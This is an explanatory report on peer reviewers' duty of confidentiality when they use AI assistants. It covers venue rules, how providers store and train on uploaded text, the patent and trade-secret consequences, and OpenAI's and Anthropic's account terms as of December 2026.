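# Confidentiality of unpublished research when peer reviewers use AI assistants

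## What reviewers promise and what happens to text given to an AI assistant

Peer review is the assessment of research by independent experts before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funding agency pays for it. The experts receive unpublished material under a duty of confidentiality. Many of them now use AI assistants (chatbots, document tools and software agents built on large language models). A reviewer who wants an assistant to summarize a manuscript, check a proof or improve the wording of a critique usually has to give it some of the manuscript. The assistant usually runs on the computers of a company, the provider, that has no agreement with the authors. Whether this breaches the duty of confidentiality, and whether it could harm the authors, depends on what the duty requires and where the text goes.

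### Who sends what to whom

In this report, "submission" means an unpublished manuscript or grant proposal that goes out for review, and "venue" means the journal, conference or funding agency that runs the review and sets its rules.

Authors send their manuscript to a journal editor, who may reject it at once or pass it to a few outside experts. These reviewers write reports and usually recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor decides. In single-blind review, the reviewers know the authors' names but the authors don't know theirs. In double-blind review neither side knows the other's names, and in open review both do. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a British charity that advises editors, wrote its general code, *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017), mainly for journals, but says much the same ethics apply to reviewing grants and conference papers.

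Computer science conferences review and publish much of the research that would go to journals in other fields. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, authors upload one PDF with up to nine pages of main text, plus references and appendices. The conference handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) also allows a ZIP file with up to 100 megabytes of code and data, so a reviewer may receive a working program and an unpublished dataset along with the paper. ICML, another machine-learning conference, planned only about three months for its 2026 cycle, with full papers due by 28 January, reviews by 12 March and decisions on 30 April.

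More people see the material in grant review. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviews applications in two stages. In the first, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*, each application goes to a review group, and at least three of its members write critiques and enter preliminary scores from 1 to 9. An application is in some ways more sensitive than a manuscript because it describes work the applicants have not yet done, so a competitor who read it could still carry out the plan first.

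Publication ends most of a paper's confidentiality, but earlier drafts and deleted results remain unpublished, and COPE tells reviewers not to reveal details of a manuscript after the review without permission from both author and journal. A rejected manuscript normally goes to another journal, so its confidentiality has to outlast the first review. A rejected grant proposal may never become public, and its authors will often rework it for a later round. The certification that NIH reviewers sign, in the version printed by NIH (2017), gives no end date for the obligation.

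### The parts of the duty

Reviewers first promise not to show the submission to anyone the venue has not authorised. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, wants manuscripts kept "strictly confidential" in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, part of a text it last revised in January 2026. COPE, which still lists its 2017 version as current, tells reviewers "Do not involve anyone else in the review of a manuscript" without the journal's permission, and this includes junior researchers they are mentoring.

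NIH's rule dates from a December 2021 notice (NOT-OD-22-044), and the American Educational Research Association reprinted the wording in *NIH Prohibits Use of Generative AI in Peer Review Process* (2023). Reviewers may not engage in "disclosing, transmitting, or discussing" applications with any other individual, "through any communication channel", unless an authorised official agrees. Transmitting an application therefore breaks the rule even if nobody reads it. However, the wording refers to people, and a company's server is not obviously an "individual", which is one reason venues have since written separate rules for AI.

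Giving a submission's content to someone unauthorised is disclosure, whether or not harm follows. A leak occurs when an unauthorised person obtains the content. Reviewers have long treated some disclosures as harmless. In January 2022, the dean's office at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York reminded faculty, in *Important information for reviewers of federal grants* (2022), that showing applications to their own trainees is "a serious violation". NIH had reported that some faculty were not following the rules.

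Reviewers also promise not to use what they read. ICMJE forbids them to appropriate authors' ideas before publication, and COPE forbids use for their own or another's advantage. NeurIPS is stricter, and lets reviewers use ideas, code or results from a submission only once these are public and the author has granted a suitable permission or licence. These rules protect ideas as well as text, so a reviewer can break them without copying any text.

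ICMJE tells reviewers not to keep a manuscript for personal use and to destroy their copies after submitting the review. NIH's 2017 certification required reviewers "to destroy, delete, and/or return all materials". ICMJE is less strict with journals, advising them to keep the original submission and reviews of a published paper for at least three years, and to delete rejected manuscripts from their systems unless local regulations require otherwise.

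The duty of confidentiality also covers the reviews and the identities of the people who wrote them. NIH reviewers may not disclose the panel's deliberations or evaluations. Under ICMJE's recommendations, editors need permission from the reviewer and the author before they publish a reviewer's comments, and the reviewer's written permission before they reveal the name behind an anonymous review. ICML (2026) tells its reviewers that reviews and discussion are confidential too, although the conference later publishes the reviews of accepted papers and of rejected papers whose authors opt in. A reviewer who pastes only a draft critique into a chatbot is therefore still handling confidential text. The *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* of ISCA, a computer-architecture conference, treat a draft review as an indirect disclosure of the paper.

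If a reviewer breaks confidentiality, a journal can do little more than stop inviting them and complain to their employer. NIH reviewers sign a confidentiality statement under penalty of a US false-statements law that allows up to five years in prison, and NIH can end a reviewer's service, refer the case to government inspectors or seek to have the reviewer barred from federal funding. National Science Foundation panelists also sign a confidentiality statement (WashU, 2023).

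### What authors stand to lose

NeurIPS says authors submit their papers "in trust that their work will not be leaked beyond the circle" of people who review it. The most familiar harm from a leak is the loss of priority, the credit for publishing a result first. A rival can gain an advantage without seeing the manuscript, since one sentence reporting which of five approaches worked can save months of research. The authors would find it very hard to prove where the rival got that information.

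Patent rights are easier to lose outright. In most countries an invention must be new on the day the inventor files for a patent. European law counts anything available to the public before that day against the application, with a narrow exception for recent disclosures that abuse the applicant's rights. US law gives inventors a year's grace after their own disclosure. Because the test is whether the public could get the information, a leak onto the open web could destroy patent rights, but an unread copy on a provider's server probably would not.

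Trade secrets have no filing date to protect them after disclosure, so their protection lasts only as long as they stay secret. NIH closes its review meetings to the public partly for this reason. A routine Federal Register notice, *Center for Scientific Review; Notice of Closed Meetings* (2022), gives as a reason that applications and discussions could disclose confidential trade secrets.

When a manuscript contains data on patients or industrial partners, a breach of confidentiality may harm people who have never heard of the review. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, lists breach of confidentiality for "unpublished content and sensitive data" first among the risks in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (2025). The authors may have promised an ethics board or a company that the data would stay with a named group of people, and a careless reviewer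 can break that promise.

Double-blind review is meant to keep authors' names from affecting the verdict, and NeurIPS rejects papers that reveal who wrote them. Reviewers also need anonymity to criticise powerful colleagues without fear of reprisal.

Reviewers can breach confidentiality without using an AI assistant. NIH (2021) wrote of "growing concerns" over breaches that included reviewers sharing confidential information, and COPE's guidelines refer to a case in which a reviewer posted a confidential draft online. The nearest precedent for the problem with AI assistants is older. In an open letter to its reviewers, which a library archived in January 2009, NIH reported that one of them had downloaded review materials in a way that let Google capture and index them, so that anyone could find them by searching. The letter does not suggest that the reviewer meant to share the materials,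 which ordinary software had copied to a place the reviewer had not thought about.

### One PDF, from upload to log

Suppose a reviewer uploads a conference paper to an AI assistant and asks which of the paper's assumptions is weakest. The file and the question are both part of the prompt. The browser encrypts the file and sends it to the provider's servers, which decrypt it. This encryption protects the paper from eavesdroppers in transit but not from the provider, whose servers hold a complete copy before the model starts processing it.

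Software on the server then extracts the text, and may also turn pages into images so that the model can process figures and equations. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, short strings of characters that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 6,000-word paper becomes roughly 8,000 tokens. Anyone who has the vocabulary can convert the numbers back into the text, so tokenizing a paper does not conceal its contents. Some tools also split long documents into passages and store a searchable index of them, which creates more copies.

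The model itself is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, written θ for short. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ; θ)

The system selects a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the list and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The paper affects the answer because its tokens are in the input, but the weights θ do not change. If the reviewer asks a follow-up question, the software supplies the earlier conversation again, including the paper. Some assistants seem to remember a user from one chat to the next, typically because the software saves notes or past chats and inserts parts of them into later prompts, which also leaves the weights unchanged.

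Training is a separate operation, and it does change the weights. The developer takes a body of text and measures how improbable the current weights make each token that actually comes next:

L(θ) = −Σ log P(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ; θ)

The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces this quantity, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. The model then assigns that text a slightly higher probability. Developers do this in dedicated runs, on text they have collected beforehand. The paper under review could affect a stranger's answers through the weights only if the provider kept it, selected it for such a collection, trained on it and released the resulting model. Hoch is referring to this route when she warns of confidential content "ingested into training sets which affect other users' outputs".

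The log links the two operations. Many providers store the prompt and the answer so that users can reopen the chat, engineers can trace faults and staff can investigate abuse. This is called retention, and it can last for years even if the provider never trains on the data. A promise not to train on prompts therefore does not limit how long the paper stays on the provider's servers or who can open it there. ICML (2026), the conference's policy on language models, requires "privacy-compliant" tools both to keep logged data out of training and to limit how long they retain data.

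Retention also conflicts with the promise to destroy copies. The ISCA organisers note that this long-standing expectation would be "challenging to enforce" once reviewers use AI tools. A reviewer can delete the PDF from a laptop, but the copy in the log remains until the provider's procedures remove it. NIH objected in *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) that AI tools offer "no guarantee of where data are being sent, saved, viewed, or used". Those verbs correspond fairly well to the upload, the log, access by people and later training, and a safeguard that deals with one of them may do nothing for the others.

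### Four kinds of access

What happens to a submission depends on how the reviewer accesses the model. A consumer account is a personal login, free or paid, under the provider's standard terms. Whether the provider may train on the chats often depends on an account setting.

An institutional account is covered by a contract between the AI provider and a university, publisher or company. The institution can negotiate how the provider stores users' text and whether it uses that text for training. The institution's administrators may also be able to see or export what staff type.

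A programming interface, or API, lets another program send prompts to the provider's model and receive the answers. Many PDF readers and reviewing tools work this way, so a submission may pass through the toolmaker's servers as well as the provider's.

A local model has weights that anyone can download and runs on hardware that the reviewer or their institution controls. The prompt stays on that hardware unless the surrounding software sends part of it elsewhere, such as to a web search engine.

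ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* (2026) counts institutional API subscriptions, consumer accounts that have opted out of training, and self-hosted models as "privacy-compliant", a grouping the conference's organisers concede is an oversimplification. A company still receives the paper and may keep it for a time under the first two options, whereas a reviewer who runs a model on their own machine need not send the paper to any company.

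## When giving a submission to an AI assistant is a breach

The argument that uploading a submission is itself a breach rests on the reviewer's promise to show it only to people the venue has authorised. Uploading gives the content to the company that runs the assistant, which the venue has not authorised. On this argument, the reviewer has disclosed the submission even if no employee opens the file and the company deletes it within the hour.

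NIH's June 2023 notice says that reviewers violate its rules if they upload or share "content or original concepts" from an application, a contract proposal or a critique with online generative AI tools. Reviewers must certify before a meeting that they will not do so. NIH explained the notice the same day in *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality*, which describes two invented reviewers. Dr. Hal feeds parts of several applications to a platform trained on public biomedical papers and starts a critique from its assessment. Dr. Smith pastes an application's abstract, aims and research strategy into a chatbot to get a first draft of a critique. Both break the rule, although no outsider reads an application in either story. NIH also widened its older rule, which had used the word "individual", so that reviewers may not share the material with any "entity", including websites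 and apps.

NIH's reasons are that nobody outside the review may receive the material and that AI tools come with no guarantee about where the data go. If a provider gave such a guarantee and kept it, only the first reason would still apply.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) followed in December 2023 with its *Notice to Research Community*, which forbids reviewers to upload any content from proposals or review records to "non-approved" generative AI tools. The notice calls the release of such content "a breach of confidentiality and a public disclosure", and treats anything uploaded to a tool outside NSF's firewall as entering the public domain. This is an overstatement, because the public cannot read a provider's logs. NSF's better argument is that once information reaches an outside entity, the agency can no longer protect it from further release, even if no leak follows.

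The word "non-approved" implies that a reviewer could use a tool NSF had approved. NSF explained that the tools of the time did not meet its standards because they might release information to a third party, and said it would reconsider as the technology changed. NIH's ban is broader. It forbids reviewers to use generative AI at all to analyse applications or write critiques. That would cover even a model on a laptop with no internet connection, which could not send data elsewhere. NIH may make an exception for technology that a reviewer needs because of a disability, provided the reviewer tells the official in charge beforehand.

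A reviewer can be punished for uploading a submission even if the upload harms nobody. Authors can hardly ever trace a leak, so a rule that applied only after harm would almost never apply. The venue regulates the upload because the reviewer can't control what happens afterwards. Harm still affects how NIH responds to a breach, since NIH says that any criminal or civil action depends on severity.

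### Processor or recipient

Reviewers may share a submission only with those the venue authorises, and any assistant that runs on a company's servers does receive the content. But the claim that the company lacks authorisation is doubtful, because reviewers already routinely give submissions to companies. Editors email manuscripts to reviewers whose university mail is stored on Microsoft's or Google's servers, and reviewers save them in folders that sync to the cloud. The *INFORMS Journal on Computing* takes manuscripts through ScholarOne, a commercial web system, according to its *Submission Guidelines*. If holding a copy were enough to make a company an unauthorised recipient, reviewing by email would have been a breach for decades.

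These companies differ from a stranger because they handle the text for a customer and have no use for it themselves. European data-protection law makes a similar distinction for personal data. A "processor" may handle data only on its customer's documented instructions, and the law does not count it as a third party. A processor that starts deciding for itself what the data are for takes on the full legal responsibilities of a "controller". The law does not protect research ideas, but the same distinction makes sense for them. A mail host that scans messages for spam is still working for its customer, whereas a company that uses the same messages to improve a product has received them for its own purposes.

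By that test, an AI provider can be either. If a university's contract forbids the provider to use prompts for anything except answering them and requires it to keep them secret, the provider is in about the same position as the university's mail host, which is often the same company. If a reviewer uses a consumer account whose terms let the provider train on chats, the provider is a recipient.

Yan, Glickman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Publishing*, report a panel of journal editors at which Paul Albert, co-editor-in-chief of *Statistics in Medicine*, compared uploading a manuscript to an AI assistant with giving it to an unapproved colleague. The comparison fits consumer accounts better than institutional ones, since a colleague reads the paper, learns from it and may work on the same problem. Mark Glickman, who chaired the panel, distinguished tools that share inputs or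 train on them from enterprise tools that keep inputs inside the institution and away from the system's developer. Many institutional accounts fall between the two, because they still send the prompt to the provider's servers, where only the contract protects it.

The comparison with email is imperfect because a venue that emails a manuscript to a university address has chosen that channel and accepted whoever runs it, but it has not chosen the reviewer's AI provider. Custom may eventually make up for the missing permission, as it did for cloud storage, but too many venues explicitly ban sharing manuscripts with AI assistants to say that it has yet. A university's contract also binds the AI provider only to the university and gives authors no promise they could enforce. The same is true of the university's email, so this objection is weaker than it first seems.

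The argument that a reviewer has breached confidentiality is therefore strong if they used a consumer account whose provider trains on chats, or any tool the venue has expressly forbidden. It is open to dispute if the venue has no AI rule and the provider is under a strict contract. A reviewer in that position can ask the editor.

### Whose permission counts

Giving a submission to an AI assistant is a breach when it is unauthorised, so permission can prevent the breach. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers should follow the journal's policy or ask before using AI. Their duty of confidentiality may prohibit uploading a submission where confidentiality "cannot be assured", unless the journal explicitly permits it.

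Editors disagree about whether the journal's permission is enough. On the panel that Yan and colleagues describe, Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at *JAMA*, argued that authors keep the rights to their writing and that nobody should upload a manuscript without their permission. A venue can reply that authors submit under its published terms, and that if those terms already allow reviewers to use certain tools, authors have had a fair chance to object. That reply is weaker when the rules change during a review. The *INFORMS Journal on Computing* revised its AI policy on 30 November 2026, and a paper submitted a month earlier may now go into an assistant its authors never expected.

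Venues can also ask authors directly, as ICML did in 2026. Minge Xie, another of the panel's editors, discussed letting authors choose between human-only and AI-assisted review, though he stressed the idea was still under debate. Journal Metrics (2026), a website for medical authors, reports that *NEJM AI* asks authors for explicit consent before its editors use AI models on papers in an invitation-only fast track. The track aims for a first decision within seven days, so authors who refuse presumably wait longer, which puts some pressure on them to consent.

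Authors cannot consent on behalf of a company that supplied data under a secrecy agreement, and they may not be able to consent on behalf of patients in a trial. Nor can they release the other reviewers' reports, which the duty of confidentiality also covers. Authors' consent makes the transfer authorised, but the provider still holds the same file for the same length of time.

### What the rules turn on

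Elsevier, the publisher of *The Lancet* and thousands of other journals, updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* in June 2026. The policy forbids reviewers to upload a manuscript, or any information from it, to an AI tool. The ban includes tools that Elsevier calls "private", meaning that they keep content no longer than the service requires, do not train on it and do not pass it to others. Elsevier's reason is that uploading to a private tool still shares unpublished research "with a third-party system", so the upload breaks the rule whatever the provider promises. The ban also covers locally hosted models, which Elsevier suggests as one way to get a private tool, although a model on the reviewer's own machine involves no third party. Elsevier may have made no exceptions because a complete ban is easier to explain to reviewers.

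The confidentiality policy of JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and its sister journals, forbids reviewers to enter "any part of the manuscript or your review" into a chatbot or similar tool, as Annette Flanagin of JAMA Network wrote in Science Editor (2025). RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, summarises *JAMA*'s 2026 guidance as a ban on "external" AI platforms. If "external" is *JAMA*'s own word, the guidance may allow reviewers to use a system the journal runs itself.

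Other venues base their rules on what the tool does with the text. *Operations Research*'s *Generative AI Guidelines* keep submissions out of "public-access" generative AI but do not define the term. It could mean a service anyone can sign up for, or one that might make the text public, and a paid personal account is hard to place under either reading. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, described the rule more clearly at the editors' panel, as a ban on systems that retain data or train on it. *Operations Research* also lets editors and reviewers use, for any paper, privacy-preserving AI techniques that conform to a set of principles written by RELX. RELX is the parent company of Elsevier, and Elsevier forbids its own reviewers to upload anything.

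The *INFORMS Journal on Computing*, from the same society, has relaxed its policy. In August 2023 it banned AI in reviewing altogether, and even forbade reviewers to upload their own reports for help with the language. Christopher Tang, then the society's vice-president for publications, sent that policy to members as a model for other journals. The current policy allows AI to assist with a review if the system, whether cloud-based or local, neither shares manuscript content nor trains on it. Reviewers had the same duty of confidentiality under both policies, but the journal changed which systems it considers a breach to use. The current policy sets no limit on retention, so a provider that stored the manuscript for a year without training on it might be allowed, unless the society's general confidentiality standards exclude it.

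The American Astronomical Society also prohibits referees from using any model that "might use uploaded material for training", and they have to check the licence themselves. Under AAS Journals' *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing*, last modified in September 2026, referees may use AI to improve the language of a report or to examine source code submitted with a manuscript, as long as they declare it. Code can be as confidential as a manuscript, so the society evidently does not regard every transfer of confidential material to an AI assistant as a breach.

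When Wang spoke in August 2026, the *Annals of Statistics* had no AI rule for reviewers and relied on its general ban on sharing manuscripts without permission. Under such a rule, reviewers have to decide for themselves whether giving a manuscript to an AI assistant counts as sharing it with the provider.

Rules can differ sharply within one field. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) compared journals in finance and accounting. The *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft or edit reports with AI if they check the output. *The Accounting Review* allows AI help with the language of a report but does not let AI read the manuscript, and *Contemporary Accounting Research* forbids reviewers to use AI tools. Computer science conferences also have different rules, but *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) found that all the policies it surveyed from the 2025–2026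 review cycles restrict sharing papers or reviews with tools that may compromise confidentiality.

| Venue | May a reviewer upload the submission? | May a reviewer upload a draft report? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | No | No |
| NSF | Only to an approved tool | Only to an approved tool |
| Elsevier | No, not even to a private tool | To a private tool, for language and structure, without manuscript content |
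| JAMA Network, as quoted in Science Editor | No | No |
| Operations Research | Not to public-access AI | Not to public-access AI |
| INFORMS Journal on Computing | If the system neither shares nor trains on it | On the same conditions |
| AAS Journals | Not to a model that might train on it | Not to a model that might train on it |

The most thorough counts of journal policies come from medicine. For *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Peer Review Among Top 100 Medical Journals*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched journal websites in June and August 2024 and found guidance at 78 journals. Of these, 46 prohibited AI in review and 32 allowed limited use. Seventy-one of the 78 (91%) barred reviewers from uploading manuscript content, including at least 25 of the 32 that allowed limited use. Confidentiality was the main reason, given by 75 journals. The researchers counted a publisher's policy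 where a journal linked to one, which may overstate how many journals had considered the matter themselves.

These figures are now out of date. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) collected policies from 48 leading medical journals in May 2026. Twenty-eight prohibited AI in review, and 18 allowed some uses, though 15 of those barred uploading manuscripts. One ran its own AI reviews and one had no policy. This sample differs from the earlier one, so comparing them does not show a trend, but medical journals had plainly not relaxed much by that spring. Among 63 AI and language-processing conferences in the same survey, only 13 prohibited AI, 32 allowed some use and 17 had no policy. Elsevier's policy, updated in June, permits AI help with a report's language. *Generative artificial intelligence is infiltrating peer review process*, a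 survey of critical-care journals, had found such help forbidden at Elsevier's *Lancet Respiratory Medicine*.

### Five hard cases

A reviewer who pastes only the abstract can still breach confidentiality. An abstract states the question, the method and the result in 200 words, which is most of what a competitor would want, and it becomes public only if the paper appears. The abstract was among the sections that NIH's Dr. Smith pasted. Elsevier forbids uploading "any part" of a manuscript, and no venue in the table has an exception for short extracts.

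It is harder to say whether submitting the reviewer's own draft report is a breach, because the reviewer wrote it. A comment such as "The introduction is too long" reveals almost nothing to the provider, but "the improvement disappears in the larger cohort" reveals an unpublished result. Elsevier lets reviewers polish a report in a private tool if they leave out the confidential content. *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, Elsevier's guide for reviewers (Panda, 2026), suggests asking for help with tone or organisation. However, the most useful parts of a report are usually specific to the manuscript, so reviewers who follow the rule strictly can send the assistant only the least useful parts. The *INFORMS Journal on Computing* is more consistent, since it applies the same conditions to the report as to the manuscript.

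A reviewer can also disclose a submission by describing its ideas, without uploading any of the text. NIH's ban covers this by including "original concepts", and Elsevier covers any "information" from a manuscript. Panda allows a background literature search if the reviewer gives no unpublished details. One workable test is whether someone who had never seen the submission could have asked the same question. Anyone could ask what is known about gut bacteria and Parkinson's disease, but a question that names the submission's strain, dose and proposed mechanism fails the test. A ban that mentions only uploading files would not cover that question, but the general duty of confidentiality does.

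Some submissions are already public as preprints, papers that authors post online before review. Operations Research lets reviewers put openly posted papers into public-access AI, and NSF lets them share publicly available information. Elsevier's rules for reviewers contain no such exception. Where the rules allow it, the safe course is to use the public version, because the submitted one may include new experiments or a longer appendix. A reviewer who names the venue in the prompt also tells the provider that the paper is under review there and who is reviewing it. Under the astronomers' guidelines, discussion with the authors and editors stays confidential even when the paper is on a preprint server.

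Grammar checkers are easy to overlook. Many now run on language models, and a browser-based checker typically sends text to the company's servers as the user types. Elsevier does not require reviewers to declare basic spelling and grammar checks, but it still bans them from sharing the manuscript. If the breach lies in the transfer, it doesn't matter whether the software receiving the text is a language model, and ICMJE's advice accordingly mentions "software or other AI technologies". Using a checker only on the reviewer's report raises the same question as giving a draft report to an AI assistant. A checker that is active while the reviewer annotates the manuscript may send out the manuscript's text without the reviewer deciding to upload it. Checkers that run entirely on the reviewer's computer avoid this problem.

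### Patents and trade secrets

An upload that breaks a venue's rules threatens the authors' patent rights only if it made the invention available to the public. The European Patent Office's standard is strict: it is enough that one member of the public could have obtained the information and had no obligation to keep it secret. The effect of an upload therefore depends largely on whether the AI provider must keep it confidential. An institutional contract with a confidentiality clause requires this, but if consumer terms let the company use chats for its own purposes, a rival trying to revoke the patent could argue that the company was such a member of the public.

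The patent's owner could argue that the AI company's privacy promises created a duty of secrecy, and that a file nobody outside the company could search for was hardly available in any practical sense. The rival would also have to prove that the upload took place. NSF's statement that uploaded material enters the public domain would help the rival very little, because it describes NSF's own confidentiality rule and patent offices apply their own tests. No court appears to have decided whether a reviewer's upload to an AI provider makes an invention public.

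The European exception for abusive disclosures covers only disclosures made within the six months before the European filing, and the abuse must be evident. A reviewer's careless upload to an AI assistant might not qualify. In case T 585/92, a board of appeal at the European Patent Office held that a government agency's mistaken early publication was not necessarily an abuse, because the state of mind of whoever disclosed the invention matters. A reviewer who pastes in a paper to save time probably means no harm either, but has promised confidentiality and, after several years of explicit bans on the practice, may find it hard to claim ignorance.

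Inventors are safer in the United States, because the one-year grace period also covers disclosures by anyone who got the invention from the inventor, directly or indirectly, and that includes a reviewer. In *Cordis v. Boston Scientific* (2009), a federal appeals court also held that papers an inventor had given to colleagues and companies were not public, partly because academic norms gave him reason to expect confidentiality. Authors who submit to a venue that promises confidentiality in writing would seem to have a stronger case than he did.

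Trade secret protection depends more on the owner's conduct. US federal law protects information that has value because others do not know it, provided the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and the European Union's 2016 directive is similar. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that owners lose their property right in a secret if they themselves disclose it to people with no obligation to protect it. If a reviewer uploads the secret against the rules, however, the reviewer may be liable for misappropriating it, and the secret can survive as long as it does not become generally known.

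A company's trade secret claim is less secure if the venue allows reviewers to use AI. An opponent could argue that a company that submitted a secret formula under such rules, without asking which tools reviewers would use, had not taken reasonable measures to protect it. That argument also appears to be untested in court. A company with a trade secret in a grant proposal would do well to read the venue's AI rules before submitting, or to leave the secret out.

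## What providers' terms say about keeping and training on prompts

Many bans on uploading submissions rest partly on the fear that the provider will train its next model on them. In April 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, argued on X that this fear is outdated, citing a post by Max Kagan. According to Blockchain.News' *Peer Review and Generative AI* (2026), Mollick wanted journals to stop assuming that every AI tool takes the data, and to require enterprise accounts or models with training switched off. The site also attributes to both men the view that contracts, audit logs and zero-retention settings can deal with storage and with access by the provider's staff, but it may have added points that were not in their short posts.

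Providers have separate rules for training on a submission and for keeping a copy of it. Under the terms in force in December 2026, Mollick is right about training for institutional accounts. For personal accounts, he is right only if the reviewer has turned off the training setting and avoids a few exceptions. Turning off training does much less to prevent copies, since providers keep one on their servers for at least some weeks with nearly every kind of account.

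### Personal accounts

OpenAI may train on chats from ChatGPT's Free plan and its paid Plus and Pro plans unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. It may also use images and uploaded files, including PDFs. To opt out, the user can switch off "Improve the model for everyone" under data controls in the settings.

OpenAI's training opt-out applies only to new conversations, so a paper uploaded before the reviewer opts out can still be used for training. Deleting the chat helps, because OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and detached them from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. A reviewer can instead upload the paper in a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not train on but may store for up to 30 days.

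Reviewers who test an author's code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have a second setting to check. Codex can work on a whole software project, and OpenAI has a separate control for training on these "full environments". According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, switching off training in ChatGPT does not change that control. Some conferences accept a paper's code along with the paper, so a reviewer who changes only the ChatGPT setting could keep the PDF out of training but not the code.

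Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to train on consumer chats only if users had agreed to it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the end of that policy for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. The new terms, which Anthropic announced on 28 August 2025, cover the Free, Pro and Max plans. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that existing users had until 28 September to decide, a deadline Anthropic later moved to 8 October. After that, they could not keep using Claude without choosing. Anthropic describes this as giving users a choice, whereas Wheeler calls it an opt-out because the company may train on chats unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are fair, but a reviewer who clicked through a pop-up in 2025 may not remember what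 they chose.

The same change extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who allow training, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The 30 days start when the user deletes the chat, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, so an undeleted chat can stay in the account's history much longer. If training is on, Anthropic may keep chats in its training pipelines in de-identified form for up to five years. A grant proposal uploaded in March 2026 could be there until March 2031, and might still be unpublished then if the funder rejected it.

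Anthropic's opt-out reaches further back than OpenAI's. When a user turns the setting off, Anthropic stops using both their earlier and new chats for future training. It does not remove the earlier chats from training runs already in progress or from models it has already trained.

De-identification protects the user more than the submission. OpenAI tries to reduce the personal information in its training data, and Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data. An unpublished theorem is not personal information, so a filter for names and phone numbers is unlikely to remove it. Unlinking a chat from the reviewer's email address also leaves the paper's title and argument unchanged.

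Anthropic's terms therefore moved in the opposite direction from what Mollick's argument suggests. A reviewer with a default Claude account had less reason to worry about training in early 2025 than at the end of 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists no further change to the training rule up to July 2026.

### Institutional accounts and APIs

Mollick's case is much stronger for accounts that an organisation buys. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, the version for universities. It has applied the same rule to its API since 1 March 2023, three months before NIH banned reviewers from using generative AI, so the distinction between kinds of account predates most of the bans. Anthropic excluded Claude for Work, Claude for Education and its API from the 2025 change. ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, quotes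 the commercial contract: "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services."

An organisation can still agree to training. OpenAI lets business customers choose to share data, and archived terms from Anthropic describe a Development Partner Program in which customers can turn on a setting that lets Anthropic train on what they submit. A university has little reason to do this, but an administrator makes the choice, and a reviewer using the university's licence might not know about it.

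Institutional accounts also store chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days, but keeps conversations in its workplace chat products so that users can return to them. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. OpenAI lets qualifying organisations set the retention period themselves, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

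The table gives the position at OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026.

| Access | Training by default? | How to change that | How long the provider keeps prompts | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes | User switches off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | No |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu | No | Organisation can opt in | Qualifying organisations set the period | No, API only |
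| OpenAI API | No | Customer can opt in | 30 days in abuse logs; stored files until deleted | With OpenAI's approval |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Yes, unless the user opts out | User switches off "Help improve Claude" | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years if training is on | No |
| Claude for Work, Enterprise | No | Organisation can opt in | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Only for Claude Code on Enterprise plans |
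| Anthropic API | No | Customer can opt in | 30 days | By agreement, with limits on the newest models |

In 2025, Google and Microsoft also had different terms for consumers and organisations. Google could use chats in the consumer version of Gemini to improve its models. Its staff and contractors read a sample of these chats, which Google kept for up to three years even if the user deleted them. Google promised organisations that bought Gemini through Google Workspace that it would not train on their prompts without permission. Microsoft trained on consumer Copilot chats unless the user opted out, but promised not to train its foundation models on prompts in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations. Google could also use prompts from the free tier of its API to improve its products, but not prompts from paying API customers. A graduate student's homemade reviewing tool might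 well have run on the free tier. Both companies revise these terms often, so a reviewer would need to check the current version.

### Exceptions that survive an opt-out or a contract

Feedback buttons are the easiest exception to trigger by accident. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates one answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that after such a rating the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after detaching it from the user's identity. A reviewer who rates a summary of a paper may therefore let the provider keep the paper and train on it. Anthropic also keeps feedback from its commercial customers for five years.

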